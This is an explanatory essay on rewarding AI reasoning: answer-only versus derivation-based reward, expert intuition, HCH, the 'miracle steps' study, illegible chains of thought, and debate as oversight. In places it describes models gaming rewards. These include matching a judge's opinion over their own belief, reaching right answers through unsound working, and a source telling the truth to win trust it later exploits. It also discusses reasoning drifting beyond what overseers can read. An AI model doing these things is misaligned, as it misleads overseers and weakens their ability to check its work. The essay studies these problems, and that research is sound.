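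Reliability matters in training even if it adds no value to an answer that is already correct. Developers who score an AI on a problem with a known answer already have that answer, and they use the score to improve the AI. A lucky guess and a reliable hunch may give the same answer, but only the hunch is worth reinforcing. Rewarding only the answer can't distinguish them in a single attempt, though reliable hunches should earn more reward over many different questions. The argument therefore supports crediting reliable intuition and treating correct answers only as evidence of it.

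### Conditions for trusting a hunch

Psychologists have studied when expert intuition is reliable. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, who typically think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act if it seems to work. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them.

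Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with rapid and unambiguous feedback, to learn them. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". They would therefore trust an experienced nurse's feeling that an infant is ill, but not a trader's feeling about a share price. When Philip Tetlock tested political experts on long-term forecasts, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

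An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how consistent the available information is, and flimsy information can be very consistent.

Even an excellent record can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. The premise about good records therefore holds only if the source did not help make its own predictions come true.

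Mathematics problems with known answers nearly meet both conditions, because the subject is perfectly regular and a model can get an immediate, unambiguous score on millions of attempts. Forecasts of next month's events have slower feedback and weaker cues. Advice about government policy over several decades meets neither condition, though a model's answers could sound just as confident.

### From checked questions to uncheckable ones

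An overseer would most like to rely on intuition where nobody can check the answer, but a track record can come only from answers that somebody has checked. Even among human experts, skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. When James Shanteau sorted professions in 1992 by whether their members showed real expertise, he put nurses, physicians and auditors on both lists.

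Financial and intelligence analysts risk being overconfident in their long-term judgements. They gain confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term judgements, but feedback on the long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein points out that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence. But they work in fields with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, so an overseer can't assume that a model will be as cautious.

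More checking may not help. Suppose an overseer starts out giving a source a 9% chance of being right about everything, a 1% chance of being right only where someone can check, and a 90% chance of being right half the time. After 20 correct answers, the probability of the last hypothesis falls below one in 100,000, and the other two rise to about 90% and 10%. Those two predict the same results on every checkable question, so another 20,000 correct answers would leave them there.

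Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an overseer can reasonably trust a source with a good record when it makes new kinds of claim, if "this process outputs true statements" was more plausible at the start than "this process outputs true statements just where I can check". A critic replied that the second hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relied on many such judgements. Even if that probability were 10%, a plan that depended on ten independent sources would have only a 35% chance that all ten were right about everything. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that failure on uncheckable questions would probably not be catastrophic in itself, but becomes so if the source tells the truth to win trust that it will later exploit.

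If the overseer could check any answer with some effort, and the model can't tell which ones the overseer will choose, a random sample is enough to judge how reliable the answers are. If more than 1% of all the answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of containing no errors. A clean sample is therefore good evidence about thousands of answers that nobody has checked, though it is no evidence about answers that are impossible to check, because they could never have been in the sample.

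### Explicit reasoning against a Ramanujan

The claim that some conclusions have no practical derivation is hard to test, because someone may find one later. Mathematicians proved most of Ramanujan's results, but it took decades. AI alignment researchers have debated the stronger claim that explicit reasoning cannot match some intuitions, even with enough people and time.

The debate concerns HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to other people, who can do the same. If each person asks ten sub-questions and the process goes six levels down, the answer draws on 1,111,111 people, each working on a small piece. HCH is a model of what explicit reasoning could achieve when divided among many people, though nobody would build it with real people. Christiano's idea was to train AI systems to approximate it.

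To oversee a model safely, HCH would need to know whatever the model knows. For example, if the model proposed a computer with a hidden back door, HCH would have to recognise the back door. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define this property. It first allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then the program in some sense "knows" that 113,327 is prime. The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions.

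The overseer A then *dominates* a computation C, from the viewpoint of some observer, if for every quantity X

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A(X) | Φ]

where E is the observer's expectation, E_A(X) is A's estimate of X, and Φ is any simple fact about what A and C believe. Suppose A puts the chance of rain at 30% and C puts it at 80%. An observer who learns both figures should then expect rain with 30% probability, because C's opinion contains nothing useful that A hasn't already taken into account. A method of answering questions is *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the version of the method matched to that computation dominates it. Christiano is mainly interested in versions that need only slightly more resources than the computation they oversee.

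*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* expresses doubt that HCH could dominate a theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. The author is sceptical because verifying Ramanujan's results is not the same as reproducing his intuitions, and the author knows of no later mathematician who has reasoned in his style. The author takes ascription universality to require reproducing the intuitions, but allows that this reading may be mistaken.

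A word puzzle in Kahneman and Klein's article shows that an answer can be easier to verify than to find. The task is to find a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people quickly think of "sky", but nearly everyone accepts it on hearing it. A large team with no flair for such puzzles could try every word in a dictionary, but it could not search for formulas this way. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ strings of 20 symbols drawn from a set of 30, so even if most are nonsense, the team would need some idea of where to look.

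A comment on the Ramanujan post suggests that HCH could get that idea by working out how the theorem-prover operates and then reasoning in the same way. Christiano hoped that HCH could match an N-step computation in kN steps, where k is a fixed number. But according to the comment, reverse-engineering could take far more steps, since it might mean untangling a convoluted algorithm and developing new theories to explain why it works. If N is a million and k is 10, HCH has ten million steps, but it needs a trillion if the number of steps required for understanding grows with the square of N.

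Another comment proposes a weaker rule, under which HCH treats any computation it can't understand within kN steps as problematic. This may be safer, but it amounts to refusing credit for Ramanujan's fraction unless someone can explain it within a limited number of steps.

Christiano concedes a good deal to the critics, because he doesn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument in its favour. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a program that makes forecasts by filling in a large table of numbers according to an unfamiliar mathematical rule. There is a kind of argument for why the rule should work, but finding that argument might be much harder than finding the rule, and a comprehensible version might be much longer than the rule. A universal reasoner would have to learn from the program's success that the method works, and then work out what else the numbers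 in the table mean.

Elsewhere Christiano says more simply that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". It has to do more only when the intuition also contains information that nobody can test against the past record. He also distinguishes having all the knowledge a model contains from understanding everything it does. Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but he thinks it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

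These replies weaken the Ramanujan objection to HCH, but they support the premise about derivations. Even Christiano, who is defending explicit reasoning as a method of oversight, expects that the best justification for some good methods will be that they work.

Ramanujan may be a poor example of such a method. The Louvain puzzle reduces to Pell's equation, which number theorists routinely solve with continued fractions, and Ramanujan had worked with them for years. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute. In another famous story, he remarks from a hospital bed that 1,729, the number of Hardy's taxi, is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. He had already written this in a notebook before he came to England. Berndt, who worked through the notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan thought out every step. If Berndt is right,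 Ramanujan had many of the missing derivations and just didn't write them down.

### Putting an intuition into words

In several professions, researchers have explained intuitions that the best practitioners could not. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about particular cases and pieced together the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall later helped turn the signs into a course for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein cite this work as an example of what careful interviewing can recover.

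Chicken sexing has a similar history. Horsey writes that farmers had needed to sex chicks for thousands of years, but that nobody found a visual way to do it until the 1920s. Teachers then taught the method by pointing out the relevant features and showing students the confusing cases. *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, describes a 1987 study in which novices improved significantly after receiving detailed instructions about what to look for.

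Horsey suspects that most skills of this kind depend on separate features, even when they feel like recognizing a whole. His main evidence comes from reading. When people are asked whether a word names a flower, they often accept "rows", which suggests that they turn letters into sounds without being aware of it.

Stating an intuition explicitly can make it more accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the formula's consistency, because a clinician could judge the same scores differently on different days.

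In all these cases, experts made one kind of judgement from fairly few cues, whereas a large model may combine millions. Christiano proposes dealing with this by putting what a model has learned from a large body of data into a form that people can read and use, an approach called "learning the prior" or "imitative generalisation".

Imagine a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a dog is a husky if the bottom of the picture is white, and then fail on huskies photographed on grass. A person would find that rule absurd, even without knowing what a husky looks like. So instead of training a network to label photographs directly, the developer searches for a set of written notes, z, that maximises

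log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that someone using the notes would give to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. "White at the bottom" and "a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both. If people find "white at the bottom" a thousand times less plausible, its total is lower by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the other rule has the higher total. People then use the notes with the highest total to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

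Under Christiano's proposal, people make their predictions using the notes, so the notes have to contain what people need to predict well. A simpler scheme would reward a model for correct predictions and penalise suspicious-sounding explanations, but nothing in it would make the explanations match whatever produced the predictions.

But the notes might need to be enormous. Describing a breed in words is harder than teaching someone with examples, and some pattern recognition may be impossible to put into words. One suggestion is to replace part of the text with a neural network whose components are labeled, for example, "detects pointed ears". People could then leave the low-level vision to the network, though someone would still have to check that the labels were accurate.

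*Notes on Learning the Prior* calls it "an understatement" to say that some details of the original idea still needed work. A reader's comment on it considers the gap between what a model can perceive and what the model's readable notes contain. To be safe, either this gap would have to be too small to matter, or developers would have to be able to stop the model from acting on anything outside its notes. The proposal therefore doesn't show that every learned intuition has an explanation that is practical to produce. If it worked, though, fewer conclusions would lack one.

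### Lost, hidden or unused

Even if some correct conclusions take too much effort to explain, withholding reward from them may not destroy the AI's ability to reach them. The effect depends on which other attempts they compete with.

Suppose a reward requires both the right answer and a sound derivation, and the developer uses DeepSeek's method of comparing 16 attempts at each question. On the Louvain puzzle, some attempts might guess a continued fraction and then justify it with Pell's equation. These would earn full marks, so training would favour the guess along with the proof, and attempts that gave only the number 204 would become rarer. The model would learn to justify its intuitions while continuing to use them.

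If the model can answer a question but never derive the answer, all 16 attempts score 0, so the question has no effect on the model. Training on other questions might still gradually weaken the model's ability to answer it.

The result changes if the model earns a small reward, say 0.2, for saying it has no derivation and declining to answer, while a bare answer still earns 0. If 12 attempts give the correct answer and 4 decline, the adjusted scores are about −0.58 for the correct answers and +1.73 for the refusals. Training then makes the model less likely to state the correct answer, but may leave its ability to reach that answer intact.

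The premise that derivation reward "trains away" an ability is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that it can keep an ability from developing. On questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, answer-only reward would strengthen a useful hunch, whereas derivation reward does nothing for it if no attempt has a valid derivation.

The example of human experts is somewhat reassuring, though not very. Experienced bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its "jizz", an overall impression that they can't break down into features. According to Horsey, they generally think such identifications need objective confirmation, yet they haven't lost the skill. He describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz was unfamiliar because it had lost its tail. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species.

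Horsey also thinks that explicit instruction helps to create expert intuition by directing attention to the right features, from which people then learn unconsciously. If models were similar, rewarding derivations could improve their hunches. But a bird-watcher who has to confirm a sighting still learns from finding out which bird it was. Under a strict derivation reward, a model learns nothing from a correct answer it can't derive, because that answer scores the same as a wrong one.

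If a model becomes less accurate after being trained to give derivations, it may have lost an ability or only stopped showing it. To find out which, a developer could ask it for bare answers to questions it used to get right. If its accuracy was still low, the developer could retrain it briefly, rewarding only correct answers. Recovery after a few hundred examples would suggest that the ability had been hidden, while needing as much training as the first time would suggest that it had been lost.

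### Reward without an independent check

The conclusion that training should reward reliable intuition treats two different situations as one. If the developer knows the correct answer, comparing the model's answer with it is enough to justify the reward, and the model's track record is irrelevant. If nobody can find out the correct answer, the track record is the only evidence available, and developers may be tempted to reward the model's unexplained conclusions because it has usually been right.

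This would repeat a mistake that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. In his example, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has no reason to think it accurate. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the match between gauge and tank as further evidence that the gauge is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think the fault is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge.

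A reward based on a model's past record would have the same defect. It would score an uncheckable answer as correct because the model gave it, even if the answer was wrong. Training on that reward would make the model more likely to repeat its current opinions, including the mistaken ones. Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank or waiting to see when the car stops. Similarly, a developer can reward answers given without a derivation only where an independent check exists or will exist later. Without such a check, a good record may still justify acting on a model's answer, but it provides no useful signal for training.

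## What models learn when only the answer is rewarded

Because answer-only reward reinforces whatever working came before a right answer, its effect depends on what that working was like.

In 2022, before the current reasoning models existed, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school word problems with feedback on either final answers or individual steps. Both led to about the same number of right answers, but feedback on answers alone left more mistakes in the working behind them. A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems to train one grader on human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers. Each grader then picked the best of many solutions, and the one trained on steps picked correct solutions more often. The graders only chose among finished solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind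 of reward would change the model that wrote them.

### Right answers from bad working

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then read its solutions to other problems, mostly from competitions, and sorted those that reached a correct answer through unsound working into six kinds.

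| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0; the solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds the fraction 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for top plus bottom, which is 29 either way |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states the rule for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is correct |
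| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the one with the largest area happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks only for the size of x |

Some of these faults are much worse than others. One extra line fixes a missing check that x isn't zero. Pólya and Mertens arrived at their conjectures by generalising from a few cases, and doing so is a fault here only because the model presents the pattern as established. A miracle step leaves no argument to repair, because the working leads to a different result and the right expression appears without being derived.

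Larger models had the same problem. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound working. They gave each question once to each of four leading models of 2025. The annotators found unsound working in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are probably far higher than on ordinary questions, because the questions were chosen to expose unsound working. o4-mini often left steps out, so the annotators couldn't always tell whether its reasoning was wrong or just missing.

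One of the questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

The sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), which multiply to 32ab. Each bracket must then equal its minimum, which forces a = 1/2 and b = 1, so there is only one pair. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried some others without success, and declared that there were no more. Its answer was correct, but its solution gives the reader no reason to believe that other pairs are impossible.

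### Memory, luck or a feel for the answer

Mang and colleagues suspected that a model produces a miracle step when it can already reach the answer without the working. To test this, they had the small model write only a final answer and collected 64 candidates for each problem using beam search, a method for finding a model's most probable outputs. The candidates included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which it had produced another kind of unsound solution.

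Mang and colleagues argue, by ruling out other explanations, that the model had memorised many of these answers before the reward training began. The competition problems were too hard to solve without working, since the model got fewer than 20% right per attempt even with full working. Blind guessing is also an unlikely explanation. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Answers in another benchmark, OlympiadBench, include formulas and functions, yet the model found them about as often. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation, and that guessing and rough heuristics may also contribute.

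The printed candidates suggest that heuristics contribute a good deal. In one 2024 AIME problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile of n, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the values of n up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809, about two fifths of 2,024. The model's other candidates included 1,012, 675, 1,350, 506, 1,518 and 404, which are roughly a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter, three quarters and a fifth of 2,024. Another problem concerns a triangle inside a circle of radius 13, and its answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates printed for it, 12 are multiples of 13. The model seems to be guessing from a sense of what form the answer should take, rather than simply recalling memorised answers, and this helps considerably when it has 64 guesses.

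The probe can't separate memory from intuition, because either would let a model answer without working through the problem. Changing the problem could separate them. If the limit in the token game is 1,000 instead of 2,024, the answer becomes 400. If the players may remove 1 or 3 tokens, the second player wins exactly when n is even, so the answer for a limit of 2,024 is 1,012. A model that had memorized the original problem would tend to keep answering 809, while one that had guessed luckily would give scattered answers. A model with real intuition for such games would be right far more often than chance over hundreds of variants, even if it could never explain why. Using problems written after the model's training data ended would also rule out memory, though not a lucky guess on any single problem.

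Remembered answers distort training more than lucky guesses do, because their effect doesn't cancel out over many questions. When a model remembers the answer to a problem, giving it directly earns the reward every time, while working it out sometimes produces a wrong answer, which earns nothing.

### Marking the working

To discourage miracle steps, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward with marks for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem, worded so that any valid method could earn full marks. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a second small model learned to reproduce those marks. That model's mark, divided by ten, became the reward. Among correct answers, about 98% of those that scored 0 had unsound working, but so did nearly 18% of those that scored 10.

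The main test used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Mang and colleagues measured the share of problems for which the model produced at least one solution with both a right answer and sound working, which they call Verified Pass@1024. This was 26.7% under answer-only reward and 62.6% under the rubric reward. They report that the scores were 31.2 and 21.3 points higher when only the answer had to be right, which implies 57.9% and 83.9%. The rubric-trained model therefore found right answers to more problems, as well as sound solutions to more of them, although nothing in its training rewarded the answer separately.

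Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell by about half. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for mistakes. But these counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the rubric could not have corrected those.

The improvement looks smaller in the solutions that people checked. Annotators judged the solutions unsound for 152 of the answer-only model's 403 correct answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). So in this sample, the rubric mostly helped the model produce more sound solutions, up from 251 to 304, and did little to reduce the number of unsound ones.

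We also can't easily attribute the gain to marking the working itself. Gemini wrote the rubrics, gave the marks and judged the results. Its verdicts matched the annotators' about 88% of the time for both models, so it doesn't seem to have favoured the model it helped train. But a mark out of ten from a much stronger model carries more information than a 1 or a 0, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of Gemini's ability.

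### Answer-only reward also improves reasoning

None of this shows that answer-only reward makes reasoning worse, and many researchers doubted that it changed reasoning much at all. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared reward-trained models with the base models they were trained from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues proposed that the training only makes a model quicker to find reasoning it already had.

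Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that a base model with hundreds of attempts often gets the answer through bad reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version rewarded only for correct answers, using up to 1,024 attempts, and counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another AI model approved the working. By this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, however many attempts both had. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on two other mathematics benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems.

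An AI judge's mistakes add up over many attempts. If the judge wrongly passes 3% of unsound solutions, and a model reaches the right answer to a problem by unsound reasoning 100 times, the chance that the judge passes at least one of them is about 95%. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge check each solution several times. The trained model still scored highly when a solution had to pass every check.

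They also offer a proof that answer-only reward should favour sound reasoning. It assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Call these two probabilities α and β, and let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With DeepSeek's method of rescaling scores within a large group, the average adjusted score is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts

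−p(α − β)/σ for unsound attempts

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound, and the answer is right for 90% of the sound attempts and 20% of the unsound ones. The sound attempts then average +1.00 and the unsound ones −0.43, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

But these are only averages. In this example, an attempt that ends in the right answer scores +1.20 whether or not its reasoning is sound. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning in general but reinforces each instance that succeeds, so Wen's and Mang's findings can both be correct. The two studies also make different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after answer-only training, while Mang and colleagues compare that training with an alternative.

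The proof's assumption can fail when a model has memorised an answer. If a model recalls the answer to a problem 95% of the time but derives it correctly only 70% of the time, β is larger than α, both signs reverse, and training favours jumping to the answer. Wen and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist, since a base model may have learned biases that happen to give right answers.

They also repeated the training themselves to see how the working changed. The share of correct answers with sound working began to rise within the first few steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. By then those questions had little effect on the training, so the flaws were likely to remain.

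Answer-only reward isn't the only source of bad working, either, since Puduppully and colleagues found it even in models trained only on valid solutions.

Whether reward training teaches a model anything new may depend on the stage of training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reward training directly to a trillion-parameter base model, using no human-written reasoning. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve expanded, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it became better at solving problems within that range. On this account, Yue and colleagues were describing the sharpening phase.

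### Chains of thought that nobody can read

A miracle step is usually easy to read, but the reasoning is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) separates these two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Answer-only reward requires neither, so in principle the text could also stop being readable.

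Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that some models already produced reasoning that people could not read. Of the 14 models in the study, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to clear prose for the final response. They did this more on harder questions. When Jose had models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the unreadable text was helping.

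The results for R1 depended on which company hosted the model. R1 is open, so many companies host it, and Jose had used one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions but used a different host, Novita. The average illegibility score, which GPT-4o assigned, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain of thought scored above 5. In the original paper, 29% of R1's chains of thought had scored above 7.

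The readable version of R1 was also more accurate, getting 29% of answers wrong compared with 40% for Jose's version. On the questions where Targon's output had been least legible, the readable version got 48% wrong and Jose's got 78% wrong. If the strange text had been an efficient private language, the model should have done worse without it, so a badly configured server is a better explanation.

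Jose replied that the argument was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thought that unreadable text might help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more. Nostalgebraist suspected that the gibberish was no better than stopping early, but hadn't tested this. The 53% drop doesn't settle whether the unreadable text helps, because cutting reasoning short can lower accuracy even when the missing part is ordinary English. Papers continue to cite the original finding. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), for example, cites it without mentioning the rerun.

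Odd language does occur in some other models. Nostalgebraist, who doubted the R1 results, says the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 typically starts out strange but readable and soon becomes incomprehensible. The evaluation group METR found a passage in GPT-5's reasoning, reproduced by Sullivan and Koller, that includes the line "Ear illusions." The forum post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulty reproducing such text in open models and warns that AI judges are a limited way to detect it.

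The Claude models in Jose's study were notably more legible, but this may be weak evidence about the effects of answer-only reward. One participant in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that Anthropic's training clearly puts pressure on the chain of thought itself. Developers publish few details about training, so outsiders can't easily tell which reward rule produced which style of reasoning.

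### Why the language can drift

Sullivan and Koller give a theoretical reason why answer-only reward allows unreadable reasoning. The expected reward is the total probability of the right answer, added up over every chain of thought that could lead to it, so the reward doesn't change if a model moves probability from a readable chain to a garbled one that ends in the same answer. They measure how far a model's output has moved from human language by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and prove that answer-only reward sets no upper limit on this drift. Training a model to imitate fixed example solutions does set a limit, because the model must then match the text of the reasoning too.

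Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable must harm performance. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure of drift, a KL divergence, includes the final answer as well as the chain of thought. As a model becomes certain of the right answer, its probability for the wrong answers people sometimes give approaches zero, and the divergence grows without limit even if the reasoning stays in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if people's reasoning on a hard problem leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same reasoning before a right answer must mean something different by it.

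To test whether drift happens in practice, they trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on school mathematics, either by rewarding only the final answer or by having them imitate written solutions. Three other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less accurately from the chains of models trained with answer-only reward. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

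Sullivan and Koller think the difference comes from how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly needed to learn to stop writing once it had answered, whereas Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers and had to find new ways of working. If so, drift should be worst on the tasks that are hardest for a model, where an overseer most needs readable reasoning. Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so a model from one run was poor at reading chains from another. But this pattern comes from three models and one dataset, and even the drifted text was far more readable than the passage from GPT-5.

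Other studies from 2026 find smaller effects. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correct answers alone lowered legibility, as scored by an AI judge, by 2.1 points, while training for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. The study's combined method averaged 94.1, so the text is still fairly readable after a two-point drop.

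Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's reasoning helps weaker models solve the same problem. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave partial ones to two small models, which had to finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The models differ in many ways besides how they were rewarded, so the correlation doesn't show that answer-only training made their reasoning less helpful.

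The trillion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained is the main counterexample. It was rewarded only for its final answer and for following a required layout, yet it began dividing its reasoning into numbered steps. On 90 AIME problems, an AI judge usually found its reasoning easier to follow than that of four other leading open models. But answer-only reward was not the only cause. Tang and colleagues found that simply scaling up the training often produced reasoning that was repetitive and hard to read. Partway through, they kept the shortest correct chain of thought for each question, had the model remove anything redundant, and retrained the base model on what was left. After this step, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

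## What an overseer gains from a stated derivation

Reasoning that an overseer can follow lets the overseer check the conclusion, and it may also show what the model relied on. Knowing this helps the overseer predict how the model will behave on the next case and notice when it got a good answer for a bad reason.

A text can do either of these jobs without the other. If a student copies an answer from a friend and then writes a correct proof, the teacher can check the answer but cannot tell where it came from. If the student instead writes "I copied this from Anna", the teacher learns the source, but has reason to believe the answer only if Anna is good at mathematics. Researchers often conflate the two jobs. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and estimates that 244 of them also treated the text as a way of interpreting the model.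 Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### When nobody can check the answer

If an overseer can confirm an answer directly, as with the Jacobian counterexample, a derivation adds little assurance. A derivation matters most when the overseer can't check the answer, because the reward then has to depend on somebody's opinion of the answer, and the model gets the most reward by matching that opinion.

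Suppose a judge scores a model's yes-or-no answers to hard physics questions and rewards the ones the judge agrees with. The judge is right 70% of the time and the model 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model gives its own answer, the judge agrees in 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68% of cases. If the model can predict the judge's opinion 90% of the time and gives that instead, it is rewarded in 90% of cases, but only about 66% of its answers are right. Training on this reward would make the model's answers much less accurate. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) warned that without a known correct answer, almost any reward is likely to favour "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors" over the answer the model believes.

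A derivation can break this link, because a judge who couldn't have solved the problem may still be able to follow the solution and change their mind. But the derivation may be too long to follow. An expert can be rightly confident of something in a minute but need hundreds of steps to prove it to a layman, partly because the layman lacks concepts the expert learned from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. An argument that is short when another AI judges it may be impossibly long when every step has to make sense to a person. If translating the argument for a person cubed the number of steps, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

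In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue about an answer and narrow the dispute at each stage until it concerns something a person can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while another model reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. The judge looks that up without having to read the rest of the program.

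This works if the reviewer can find the mistake.

### A flaw that nobody can point to

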